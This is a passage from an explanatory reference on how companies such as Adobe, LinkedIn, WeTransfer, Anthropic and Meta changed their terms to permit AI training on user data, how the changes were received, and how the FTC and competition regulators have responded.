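Adobe's re-acceptance prompt was hard to miss and identified the sections that had changed, but it did not show the old wording beside the new or explain why Adobe needed access to users' content. It also left out the limits in section 2.2, so the summary sounded broader than the clause itself. Thacker writes that for many people the prompt was the first sign that Adobe could access their content, and they had no easy way to tell that most of the clause was old. Belsky later acknowledged on X that the company had to be clearer when summarising terms in pop-ups.

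Before its 2020 terms took effect, Adobe published a help page that described practical consequences, such as pooled storage for businesses, and warned users they would have to accept the new terms. In 2024, it published the marked-up text only after the accusations had spread.

News reports also confused old and new wording. Malwarebytes presented the broad licence and the disclaimer about business users' other agreements as part of the update, although both had been in the 2022 version. Thurrott's *Adobe Reiterates It Does Not Train Firefly AI on Customer Content* described section 4.1 as a new clause, but Adobe had changed only a few words of it. TechSpot wrongly reported that the terms had gone 11 years without an update.

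PC Perspective's *Late To The Party, Adobe Users Finally Upset* (2024) argued that Adobe had not changed its policy, only worded it clearly enough for more people to notice. This is largely right about Adobe's access to users' content and rebuts the charge that Adobe had just seized new rights, but it doesn't address the objections of people who disliked the policy once they knew about it.

A term can also come to matter more without being edited. Adobe's 2018 terms allowed machine learning to improve its services, before its image generator, Firefly, existed. By 2024 much the same words could plausibly cover training an image generator on customers' work, and comparing the versions would not have revealed the difference. A commentator quoted in *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* noted that Slack, the workplace messaging service, had recently got into trouble for the opposite reason, because it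 had failed to update its privacy principles when generative AI arrived.

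## Does announcing a change prevent a backlash? Cases from LinkedIn in 2024 to Meta in 2026

Zoom's users discovered its AI clauses about 18 weeks after the company published them, and Adobe's users learned of an edit from a prompt that blocked their software. Between 2024 and 2026, LinkedIn, WeTransfer, Anthropic and Meta each gave some notice of new terms but still faced a backlash. Notice did affect when people could object, and WeTransfer and Meta both dropped disputed wording before it was due to apply to existing customers.

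### LinkedIn: training before the terms changed

On 18 September 2024 the technology news site 404 Media reported that LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site, was training generative AI on members' data and had not yet updated its terms to cover this. Members could find a new switch in their account settings labelled "Data for Generative AI Improvement", which LinkedIn had turned on for them.

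LinkedIn revised its privacy policy that day and published a blog post about the changes. An amended user agreement took effect on 20 November, so members had two months' notice of the new contract but no notice before LinkedIn began using their data in the new way. They could switch this use off, but LinkedIn acknowledged that doing so would not affect training it had already done.

Zoom and Adobe had denied using customers' content in the way critics feared, but LinkedIn acknowledged the training, so its critics did not have to argue about what its wording might permit. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objected that an opt-out did not adequately protect people. LinkedIn had excluded members in the European Economic Area and Switzerland from the start, but not those in the UK. On 20 September the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's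 Office, announced that LinkedIn had suspended training on UK members' information after the regulator raised concerns.

The suspension lasted about 13 months. In September 2025 LinkedIn announced that on 3 November it would begin training on data from members in the UK and other places it had excluded, unless they opted out. This time members had several weeks to do so before training began.

### WeTransfer: a clause withdrawn before its start date

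In the summer of 2025, WeTransfer, a Dutch service for sending large files, published new terms that were due to apply to existing users from 8 August. Clause 6.3 gave the company a perpetual, transferable licence to users' files for operating, "commercializing" and improving its service or new technologies. One listed purpose was to "improve performance of machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process".

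Many film-makers, illustrators and writers use WeTransfer to send unpublished work to clients. In mid-July some of them concluded that the company planned to train AI on that work or sell it. The clause did not mention generative AI, and its only example of a machine-learning purpose was moderation. But the licence also covered new technologies and services, so it could have included a model that generates images.

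WeTransfer replaced the clause on 15 July. It told the BBC that it did not use AI to process the files people sent and did not sell them, and that it had mentioned machine learning to allow for AI moderation in future. The new clause, which was much shorter, gave WeTransfer a royalty-free licence for "operating, developing, and improving the Service" and did not mention machine learning or commercialisation.

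The disputed wording therefore never applied to existing users. It is less clear what they gained from the replacement. Like Zoom with its service generated data, WeTransfer deleted the alarming words without adding a ban on AI training, and a company could train a model to develop or improve its service. WeTransfer gave its firm assurance about AI in public statements rather than in the terms.

### Anthropic: a choice with a disputed default

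On 28 August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, announced that it would train its models on the chats and coding sessions of consumers who allowed it. Until then it had not trained on these conversations, with exceptions such as feedback that users submitted. The change covered free and paid individual accounts but not Anthropic's products for businesses, schools and governments. Anthropic would keep data for up to five years if users allowed training, and for 30 days if they refused.

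Existing users saw a prompt inside the product asking them to choose by 28 September, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue. The new rules applied only to new or resumed chats, which made the change much less retroactive than it could have been.

Most of the criticism concerned the design of the prompt. It had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a switch for training that was on by default. Someone who pressed the button without looking closely would have agreed to both the terms and the training. Zoom's pre-ticked data-sharing box had raised much the same problem two years earlier. Users could turn the switch off in the prompt or later in their settings, but turning it off later would not remove their data from models already trained.

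When the terms took effect, users could still refuse training and keep the product, which an ordinary re-acceptance prompt does not allow. But they had to opt out, since anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training.

### What Meta planned for business accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced a change in 2026 that offered no such choice. A new version of its Commercial Terms, the contract for anyone who uses its products for business, was due to take effect on 30 October. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) explains that the terms cover companies that only manage a Facebook Page or a WhatsApp channel, as well as those that buy advertising.

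In that version, account holders authorised Meta, "or any entity acting on our behalf", to collect content from their websites with crawlers and scrapers, programs that visit web pages and copy what they find. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the clause, which covered sites "associated with your products or services" and any others "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products. Another sentence let Meta use "any content" from these sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products and services.

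Suppose a local newspaper posts links on a Facebook Page but has never bought an advertisement. Under the old Commercial Terms, it had not given Meta permission to crawl its website. By keeping its Page after 30 October, it would have authorised Meta to copy its articles and train products on them without payment. The clause also let Meta "create test credentials" to access sites but did not say what they were for, so Meta might have argued that it could use them to reach articles behind a login page.

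The clause could not grant Meta rights that account holders did not have. For example, a bakery that links to a newspaper article cannot license the article to Meta, because the bakery does not own it. But the newspaper probably had a business account too. Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) quotes Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, which noted that virtually every news organisation, including Nieman Lab, had at least one.

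Meta already had permission to crawl advertisers' sites under its Self-Serve Ad Terms, dated 22 August 2025. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) describes the October text as widening rights that ad buyers had already granted. The existing permission also covers training, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026).

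| Text | Whose websites Meta could crawl | What it could do with the content |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, March 2024 | No crawling clause | No crawling clause |
| Self-Serve Ad Terms, August 2025 | Advertisers' | Uses include training |
| Preview of new Commercial Terms, as first reported on 15 October 2026 | Any business user's | Develop, improve, research and train any Meta product, among other uses |
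| Preview as revised on 16 October 2026 | Any business user's | The same list without "train", for advertising and business products only |

Meta published the new text on a preview page and announced the update in its Business Help Center. It is unclear whether it also notified account holders by email or in its apps. A business that objected could do little, because the existing terms required anyone who disagreed with an update to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes", as ConductAtlas records. The technology blogger Nick Heer likewise saw no way to opt out short of deleting the account (Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*).

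### From Nieman Lab's report to the pause

Nieman Lab published its first report on 15 October, 15 days before the terms were due to take effect. Three legal experts read the preview at its request and thought Meta could use the text to argue that it was entitled to scrape news sites and train its AI products on the content. The next day the News/Media Alliance (2026), a US publishers' group, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal".

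That Friday afternoon Meta revised the preview, deleting the word "train" and limiting the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". A week later, on 23 October, it postponed the start date from 30 October to 20 November. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), Nieman Lab's own account of the dispute, gives this order of events.

Other reports describe the removal differently. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, places the removal of "train" after the postponement. That cannot be right, because Nieman Lab had reported the removal on 17 October, six days before the postponement. Bot Mutiny, following The Verge, dates the removal to Saturday 17 October and treats the whole sentence about permitted uses as deleted. So Meta first tried to keep its timetable by changing the wording, and postponed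 the change only when the objections continued.

On 21 October Nieman Lab reported that UK politicians and German publishers were asking regulators to block Meta's terms. In the United States, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to withdraw the terms.

On 28 October Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, promised "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders" before any policy change. He expected that the consultation might run past 20 November, in which case Meta would delay the terms again. The same day, the Oslo District Court suspended the terms in Norway. *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), a statement from the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), indicates that the industry had gone to court only that week. A Brazilian court also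 issued a preliminary injunction in a case brought by media organisations, and on 30 October the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation.

On 5 November Meta took down the preview. A notice in the Business Help Center said that the updates "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026", and that the existing terms still applied. The pause covered the Commercial Terms, the Product Catalog Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, and Meta set no new date for the updates.

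The CMA dates the pause to 28 October, probably because it counts Stone's promise of a consultation. Under that promise, a further delay depended on how long the consultation took, whereas the later notice cancelled the November date outright. Many pressures arrived in the same fortnight, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them, though the CMA links the first postponement to its own "active engagement" with Meta.

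On 10 November Southern pointed out that the ad terms still in force after the pause let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. Because Meta removed the preview, anyone who wants to check the disputed wording now needs an archived copy or a quotation in the press.

### Meta's defence and the lawyers' reply

Meta maintained that critics had misunderstood the clause's purpose. The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, quotes a 16 October post in which Stone wrote that Meta wanted to "pull accurate information about products for sale on third-party websites" for its ads and recommendations, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". This is a plausible reason to crawl a business's website. If a shop lowers the price of its shoes, Meta needs the new price to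 show a correct advertisement.

Meta also denied that its conduct would change. A spokesperson told Ars Technica, in the report quoted by Slashdot, that "there is no change to how Meta uses web crawlers". Meta told Nieman Lab that it had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring robots.txt, the file where a website lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Meta still gave news organisations instructions for blocking its crawlers.

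The lawyers Nieman Lab consulted thought that, even after the revision of 16 October, the wording still permitted broad scraping and might override robots.txt, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026). A robots.txt file is a site owner's instruction to crawlers. If the owner had also accepted a contract that authorised crawling, Meta could argue that the contract took priority.

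Deleting "train" did not clearly rule out training either, because Meta could still use content to "develop" and "improve" products, and training a model is one way to do both. Limiting the use to advertising and business products was a bigger concession, because it appeared to exclude a general-purpose chatbot. But Meta's advertising products include generative AI, which has its own document among the four Meta was revising.

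As in Zoom's case, a broad permission does not show what the company intended to do. But Meta's wording was much broader than it needed to be for the purpose Stone described. A clause about product listings could have specified prices, descriptions and availability instead of "any content". Heer doubted that a social media promise from a company with Meta's reputation was worth much, especially when the contract allowed more.

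Outsiders can test part of the denial. A website's server keeps a log of visits, and well-behaved crawlers identify themselves, so a publisher can see whether Meta's crawlers have started to fetch more of its pages. Zoom's customers had no such way to check what Zoom did with recordings on its own servers. But a publisher can't tell from the log what Meta does with the pages after copying them, or whether a contractor has collected them under another name.

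Publishers thought copyright law gave Meta another motive. US courts have given mixed answers on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, which is copying the law allows without the owner's permission. If account holders gave permission, Meta would not need to rely on fair use. Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by seeking consent Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required". Her argument goes too far, since a company may ask for permission as a precaution even if it believes it needs none. But whatever Meta believed about the law, a free licence obtained through a Facebook Page would have weakened the bargaining position of news publishers, who hoped to charge AI developers for their archives.

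### Why competition law became the tool

Other areas of law fitted the dispute less well. Under contract law, a business that kept its account would have agreed to the clause. Consumer law mostly protects individuals, and the change would have been hard to call deceptive because Meta had published the clause openly. Data protection law covers personal information, but publishers wanted to protect their articles. A copyright claim requires use without permission, and the clause was written to give Meta that permission.

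Competition law starts with whether a customer had a realistic alternative. Under the UK's Competition Act 1998, the CMA must show that a company holds a dominant position in a particular market and has abused it. One form of abuse is imposing unfair trading conditions on businesses that depend on the company. Those businesses' consent is a weak defence, because a dominant company can get them to agree to almost anything.

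A publisher was formally free to leave Meta, but its readers would have stayed on Facebook and Instagram and seen articles from its rivals there. Each publisher faced the same calculation, so nearly all could be expected to accept a term they would have refused if they could have acted together. The CMA (2026) based its concern on this dependence, citing the thousands of UK businesses that rely on Meta to reach customers and audiences, and their lack of choice over whether and how Meta used their content.

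The CMA used the 1998 Act partly because it could start at once. The UK has a newer regime for digital markets, but the CMA's powers under it are limited unless it has designated a company as having "strategic market status". It had not designated Meta, and it was due to consider its next proposals for designation in spring 2027. The 1998 Act also allows interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent significant damage while an investigation continues.

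Although the preview prompted the investigation, the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) states that the regulator will examine Meta's "existing commercial terms, or revisions to those terms". Pausing the revisions therefore does not end the case. The CMA has not decided that Meta broke the law, and it expects to gather information until January 2027. It may then close the investigation or, if it provisionally finds an infringement, send Meta a formal statement of objections.

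The Norwegian court moved faster. Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, who chairs the board of MBL, told the Associated Press that the court had agreed that Meta held a dominant position and that the new terms were unreasonable. She was speaking for the winning side about a temporary ruling, and the court had yet to assess the terms in full. Reports also differ on how many companies brought the case. The Associated Press mentions 180 media companies, while EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) gives MBL's figure of ten. Most likely, ten companies sued with the support of the others.

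The Norwegian publishers thought the postponement had left three demands unmet. They wanted Meta to commit in its terms to respecting publishers' objections to scraping. They wanted it to use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. They also wanted an assurance that Meta would not make publishers who refused the terms less visible on its platforms. Without that assurance, a right to refuse would be of little use to a publisher that depends on Facebook for readers.

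The European Commission discussed the terms with Meta and welcomed the postponement. A spokeswoman cited the EU's ban on abuse of a dominant market position and a separate rule requiring "gatekeeper" companies, including Meta, to offer fair terms to businesses on their social platforms. No one appeared to have sued over the terms in the United States by 3 November.

Competition law is a limited remedy for one-sided terms. Meta can dispute how regulators define the market, for example by pointing out that publishers also reach readers through search engines, newsletters and other social networks. Full investigations take a long time. Competition law also does nothing about the same clause in a small company's terms. WeTransfer's customers could move to another file-sharing service, so they had more commercial influence over the company than a Norwegian newspaper had over Meta, but they probably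 had no competition case.

### What announcement did and did not do

Notice gave opponents time to act before the terms took effect. Meta's critics had only 15 days between Nieman Lab's first report and the original start date, but that was enough time to win changes to the wording and then a postponement. The postponement gave a court and a regulator time to intervene. If Meta had silently put the clause into force and used it, a judge would have had to undo that use, which would have been much harder.

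Announcing the change did not ensure that the people affected understood it. Meta's preview was public, but the wider discussion began when journalists read it and asked lawyers what it meant. A small business with a Facebook Page is unlikely to do either. News publishers were unusually well placed to resist because they had reporters, lawyers, trade associations and a direct financial interest in the clause. If the term had harmed hairdressers instead, the preview might have passed unnoticed.

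Announcing a change also did not by itself give users a right to refuse it. Anthropic's users could refuse, and the argument was about the switch for doing so, while Meta's account holders could not, and the argument was about whether Meta could impose the terms at all. LinkedIn's case suggests that the date of the announcement also has to be compared with the date of the conduct, because two months' notice of a contract is of limited use to someone whose data the company is already processing.

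These cases cannot show how often announcing a change prevents a backlash, because changes that nobody disputes rarely make the news. Many announced changes have presumably passed without complaint, either because they were harmless or because nobody read them.

A company that considered only the risk of bad publicity might conclude from these cases that silence is safer. WeTransfer and Meta published their plans early and lost the wording they wanted. Zoom's silent edit went largely unnoticed for months, and Meta's permission to crawl advertisers' sites had been in its ad terms for nearly 14 months when the October dispute began. The law can make silence less attractive if a silent edit carries penalties that an announced one does not.

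## What did the Federal Trade Commission warn in 2024, and what stands behind it?

On 13 February 2024, Federal Trade Commission staff warned companies in a post on the agency's *Technology Blog* (2024) that "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive". The FTC already had Zoom under a consent order, and the post extended the message to AI developers in general. It relied on settlements going back to 2004. These settlements give the FTC a reasonable case against a company that quietly rewrites a specific promise and applies the new text to data it already holds. They are less useful against other silent changes, and the FTC has since become more cautious about the legal theory that matters most here.

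### What the staff post warned against

The FTC staff began by describing a conflict of interest at companies developing AI. These companies want more data, and their own users may be the easiest source of it, but many have promised to protect users' information. A company can escape the conflict by rewriting the promise, and it can avoid a backlash by doing so quietly.

Staff then wrote that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to adopt a more permissive practice, such as sharing data with third parties or using it for AI training, and to inform consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms of service or privacy policy. They stated more categorically that a business that collects data under one set of privacy commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments". They added that when a company attracts users with a promise and then withdraws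 it, those who find it hard to switch services may have no recourse.

The post created no new rule, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in the title of its client alert, *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024). The warning rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false, provided it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

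VentureBeat thought the warning came late because the Zoom dispute was already six months old. But FTC staff cited two older cases, one against a seller of reading courses and one against a genetic testing company.

### Gateway Learning, the model case

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics", a range of children's reading and maths products, to parents through its website. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp*, quotes the company's privacy policy of December 2001. Gateway said in the policy that it did not "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and that it gave no one any information about children under 13. It also promised to notify customers of any material change to its practices, on the site or by email, and to let them opt out.

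In April 2003, without asking anyone's permission, Gateway began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's gender and age range. Marketers used the information to send mail and make sales calls.

On 20 June Gateway posted a revised policy, under which it might "from time to time" provide names, addresses and phone numbers to "reputable companies" unless a customer objected. It did not alert people to the change, and it continued to rent information it had collected under the old policy. It suspended the rentals around 1 July, having earned about $4,608 from them. When it revised the policy again on 17 July, it added the date of the update to the link.

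The rentals began more than two months before the edit, so for most of the rental period Gateway was breaking the policy on its own website. The changed text is relevant to only about the last 11 days. In their 2024 summary, FTC staff mentioned the changed policy but not the earlier rentals, which makes the case look more purely like silent editing than it was.

The FTC drew three separate charges from these events.

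One of the FTC's charges was deception, because Gateway had promised not to rent customers' information without consent or pass on anything about young children, and then did both. The charge would have stood even if Gateway had never changed its policy, and a new policy in June could not excuse rentals in April. The June version still included the promise about children, so Gateway was breaking its new policy as well as its old one.

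The charge most relevant to AI training was unfair retroactive application. Gateway had posted material changes that contradicted its original promise, then applied them to information people had supplied under that promise. Those customers could not reasonably avoid this, because Gateway already had their details when the text changed. The FTC needed to show injury, not that the new policy was false. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* identified the injury as unwanted direct mail and telemarketing calls, which is a fairly modest harm to call substantial.

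The FTC also charged Gateway with breaking its promise to notify customers of changes "on this Site or by e-mail." Gateway had posted the new policy on its site, but the FTC did not accept this as notice because nothing on the page indicated that the policy had materially changed, or where. On this reading, a company that promises to notify people of a change has to do more than replace the document.

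Gateway settled in 2004. The order required it to get opt-in consent before disclosing information collected before 20 June 2003, and before applying any later material change to information it already held. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway also had to hand over the $4,608 and keep copies of its privacy statements. The commissioners approved the settlement 5–0, and the FTC described the case as its first over a material change to a privacy policy.

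### Facebook: a change that users saw but could not understand

The FTC brought a similar charge against Facebook in a complaint it announced in November 2011 and issued in July 2012. According to *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, Facebook changed its privacy policy in November 2009 to classify certain information as "publicly available", including users' profile pictures, lists of friends and the pages they followed. In December Facebook put the policy into effect and overrode settings that people had used to restrict this information. About 586,000 users, for example, had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile.

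Facebook made every user click through a multi-page notice it called the Privacy Wizard, so this change was not silent in the ordinary sense. In the notice, Facebook told users that the changes would give them "more control" and that some information, such as their name and current city, would be public. It also offered to preserve their "Old Settings" for ten types of information. But a user who had limited their friend list to "Only Friends" would not have learned from the notice that Facebook was about to cancel that choice.

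In Count 2, the FTC treated the omission as deceptive. Count 3 concerned retroactive application, as in Gateway. The FTC alleged that Facebook had materially changed its promises about what users could keep private and applied the change to information it had already collected, without their informed consent. It also alleged that a public list of friends could reveal a person's sexual orientation or political views to an employer or a government.

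Even a conspicuous notice may therefore fail to satisfy Section 5 if it leaves out the fact people most need. This is relevant to re-acceptance prompts like the one Adobe used in 2024, although that prompt did at least identify the sections that had changed.

The resulting order required Facebook to give clear notice and obtain "affirmative express consent" before sharing previously collected information with third parties in ways that materially exceeded users' privacy settings. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) defines a material practice as one "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". Because the consent requirement covered sharing with third parties, it would not by itself have stopped Facebook from using the same information in new ways internally, such as to train a model.

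### 1Health: a changed text without changed conduct

The genetic testing company in the 2024 post was 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*, its privacy policy until April 2020 allowed it to share customers' personal information only in narrow circumstances, such as with a customer's doctor or the laboratory that ran the test. New policies in April and December 2020 let it share information with companies such as pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers so they could promote their own products. The new policies applied to all customers, including those who had bought a DNA test kit years earlier and never returned. 1Health posted the policies but did nothing else to tell those earlier customers or ask for their consent.

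The FTC acknowledged that 1Health "has not yet implemented the broader information sharing practices". Count V of the complaint nevertheless called the policy change unfair, because the company could start sharing DNA results with supermarkets and others at any time without further notice, and because exposure of genetic information can lead to discrimination or damage a person's finances or reputation. The FTC challenged 1Health's new policy on its own, whereas in Gateway it had also challenged the rentals made under the new policy.

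1Health also had a better answer on notice than Gateway did. Its old policy contained a standard unilateral change clause, which said the company would announce material changes by posting the new version or through the service, and that any later use counted as agreement. 1Health did what it had promised, and the FTC did not accuse it of failing to notify users as promised, so the unfairness charge had to rest on other grounds.

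The FTC finalised the settlement in September 2023. 1Health had to pay $75,000, which the agency intended to use for refunds, and to get consent before sharing health data with third parties, whether customers had supplied the data before or after the 2020 changes. The complaint had four other counts, about security, deletion and the destruction of saliva samples, so the payment was not for the silent edit alone. The company had also left health or genetic records of more than 2,600 people publicly accessible online.

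The FTC had already called retroactive changes unfair in its complaints against Gateway and Facebook, before it brought the same charge against 1Health.io. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against 1Health.io for Inadequate Protection of Genetic Data* (2023) is therefore not quite right to present the unfairness charge as a sign that the agency was expanding its reach because it had historically treated such changes as deceptive. The larger step was to bring the charge before the company had acted on its new text.

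| Case | How users could learn of the change | What the company did with existing data | Charges about the change or the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway Learning, 2004 | New policy on the website | Rented it out before and after the edit | Broken promise; unfair retroactive change; broken promise to notify |
| Facebook, 2011 | Compulsory notice that omitted key facts | Made it public despite users' settings | Deceptive omission; unfair retroactive change |
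| 1Health, 2023 | New policies on the website | Nothing new yet | Unfair retroactive change |
| OkCupid and Match, 2026 | No change to the policy at issue | Gave it to an outside company | Broken promise |

### Settlements are not court rulings

Gateway, Facebook and 1Health all settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC's theories were correct. The agency issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof. Gateway did not admit a violation in its settlement, and Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented in the Facebook case.

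A court might not regard sales calls as a substantial injury. It might also hold that a company that has changed its policy but shared nothing has not yet injured anyone, or that a customer who accepted a change clause could have avoided the harm by closing the account. According to the FTC, Samuel Levine, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said when the agency announced the 1Health case that the law forbids a company to make material changes to its privacy policy and unilaterally apply them to data it already holds. That is the agency's interpretation of Section 5, which bans unfair and deceptive practices in general terms and does not mention privacy policies.

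A consent order also binds only the company that signed it. For other companies, the three cases are evidence of what the FTC might pursue. Gateway's order was itself due to lapse in 2024, after 20 years.

A company under an FTC order can face far more serious consequences for a second offence than for the first. Facebook's 2012 order required no payment. When the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated it, the company faced a civil penalty of $5 billion, which the FTC called record-breaking. In 2023 the maximum penalty for breaching an order was $50,120 per violation, which adds up quickly for a company with millions of users. Zoom was under an order during its dispute. Most companies that might be tempted to edit their terms quietly are not under one, and the sums that Gateway and 1Health paid would not deter a large AI developer.

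### How far the warning reaches

Suppose Maria's photo storage service, from the start of this reference, had promised never to use customers' photos for AI training, then silently replaced that promise and trained a model on the 3,000 pictures she had already uploaded. That is close to what Gateway did, and it fits the staff warning exactly. Small changes to these facts would weaken the case against the company.

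Suppose the new term covers only photos that Maria uploads after the edit. Beales's principle allows a company to change its rules for the future, and the Gateway order required opt-in consent only for information collected before a change. The staff post describes an amendment that is both surreptitious and retroactive. The FTC could still argue that the company misled Maria by omission, because she kept uploading photos, believing the old promise still held. That argument seems reasonable, but none of these cases tested it. Anthropic's 2025 change was even less like the amendment in the staff post, because it applied only to new or resumed chats and the company asked users about it.

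If a company makes a retroactive change but never promised to notify anyone of changes, it can't be charged with breaking a promise to notify. This would be common, since most of the companies in Boyack's study promised no notice. A company that promises notice takes on a legal risk that its less forthcoming rivals avoid. A company that made no such promise could still be charged with unfairness, at least in the FTC's view, since 1Health's change clause did not protect that company. Whether such a clause makes the new term contractually binding is a separate question from whether the company broke consumer protection law by relying on it.

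The case is weakest against a company that made no earlier promise. In the unfairness counts against Gateway, Facebook and 1Health, the FTC alleged that a new text or practice conflicted with an earlier commitment. If Maria's service had always claimed a broad licence to use her photos to improve its products, it would have no commitment to break. Adobe's terms had permitted machine learning on customers' content since 2018, so explicitly mentioning AI training in 2024 would arguably have only spelled out an old permission.

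Katie Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, made this argument about Zoom. She told VentureBeat that if Zoom had changed its terms quietly, the likely reason was that "the change wasn't material", because Zoom was only stating more explicitly what it already had the right to do. The argument is sound if the earlier terms gave Zoom that right. But the FTC judges materiality by the effect on consumers' choices, and customers may care a great deal about a permission even if it is old. Bellingcat planned to leave Zoom once the wording became widely known.

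A company can also mislead people by not mentioning AI training. In an earlier post, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency warned AI companies against deceiving people about data collection "explicitly or implicitly, by inclusion or by omission". A service that advertised itself as a private family album and never mentioned training might fit that description. But the FTC would have to prove what reasonable customers understood from the advertising, which is harder than comparing two versions of a policy.

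Specific promises thus create more legal risk than vague ones. Zoom's vaguer clause on service-generated data and WeTransfer's shortened licence contain fewer specific promises that the FTC could accuse the companies of breaking.

Like Gateway, LinkedIn started using data in a new way in 2024 before it revised its policy. But Gateway had expressly ruled out what it then did, and LinkedIn may not have. A case against LinkedIn would have needed something in its earlier statements to members that ruled out AI training.

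The warning mostly doesn't cover changes that a company announces in advance. The week staff published it, authors objected to new terms at Findaway Voices, Spotify's audiobook platform for independent writers, because they feared the terms would allow AI training on narrators' recordings. They did not complain about secrecy, and VentureBeat reported that Spotify had shared the text a month before its start date of 15 March and was already promising to clarify it.

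### No case yet over a silent change for AI training

Staff ended the 2024 post by promising that the FTC would keep acting against companies that secretly rewrite their terms so they can use consumer data for product development. The agency does not appear to have charged any company with doing this for AI training, before or since.

The FTC has brought similar cases. The 1Health case involved a silent change, but the new text concerned sharing data with retailers. Gardner pointed to settlements in May 2023 with Amazon and its doorbell-camera company, Ring, which did concern training. The issue in those cases was whether the companies had been clear and accurate with customers about that use of their data, rather than an edit to the terms.

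The absence of a case does not show that the conduct is rare, because outsiders can recover an old policy from an archive but can rarely find out what data a company has used to train a model. The 1Health approach would avoid this problem, since the FTC could challenge the new text without proving that any training had taken place. It is also the approach the present Commission seems least likely to take.

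### OkCupid and enforcement in 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. It was the agency's first privacy case under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chair, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026).

The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, without restricting how the company could use them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company. Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but asked for the data because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and affiliates, or after giving users a chance to opt out.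 The sharing with Clarifai met none of these conditions. The FTC also accused OkCupid and Match of concealing the arrangement since September 2014, including by trying to obstruct the investigation.

The FTC accused OkCupid of breaking a promise, the simplest of the three theories in Gateway. Nobody accused it of editing its policy to permit the transfer. Christopher Mufarrige, who now runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the announcement that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make". That commitment covers a company that breaks a promise still in its policy, but it applies less clearly to one that rewrites the promise first.

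The remedies were light. OkCupid and Match did not have to pay anything or delete any data, as Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. Venable noted that the order also lacked the ongoing compliance programme and consumer notification requirement found in many earlier privacy settlements. The order mainly prohibits the companies from misrepresenting their data practices and privacy controls. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, it lasts ten years once approved by the federal court in Texas.

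Deletion orders are especially important in AI cases. Without one, a company that quietly changed its terms and trained a model on old data could keep the model and only have to promise to be truthful in future, which would do little to discourage other companies. Under the previous chair, Lina Khan, the FTC often required companies to delete data, and sometimes the algorithms built from it. Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference on the day of the OkCupid announcement that people regard such orders as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out.

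The FTC has also grown more reluctant to call a practice unfair. In December 2025, it reopened and set aside its own consent order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews (Mondaq, *Privacy Law Recap 2025*). The agency had concluded that the complaint did not support a violation of Section 5, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power.

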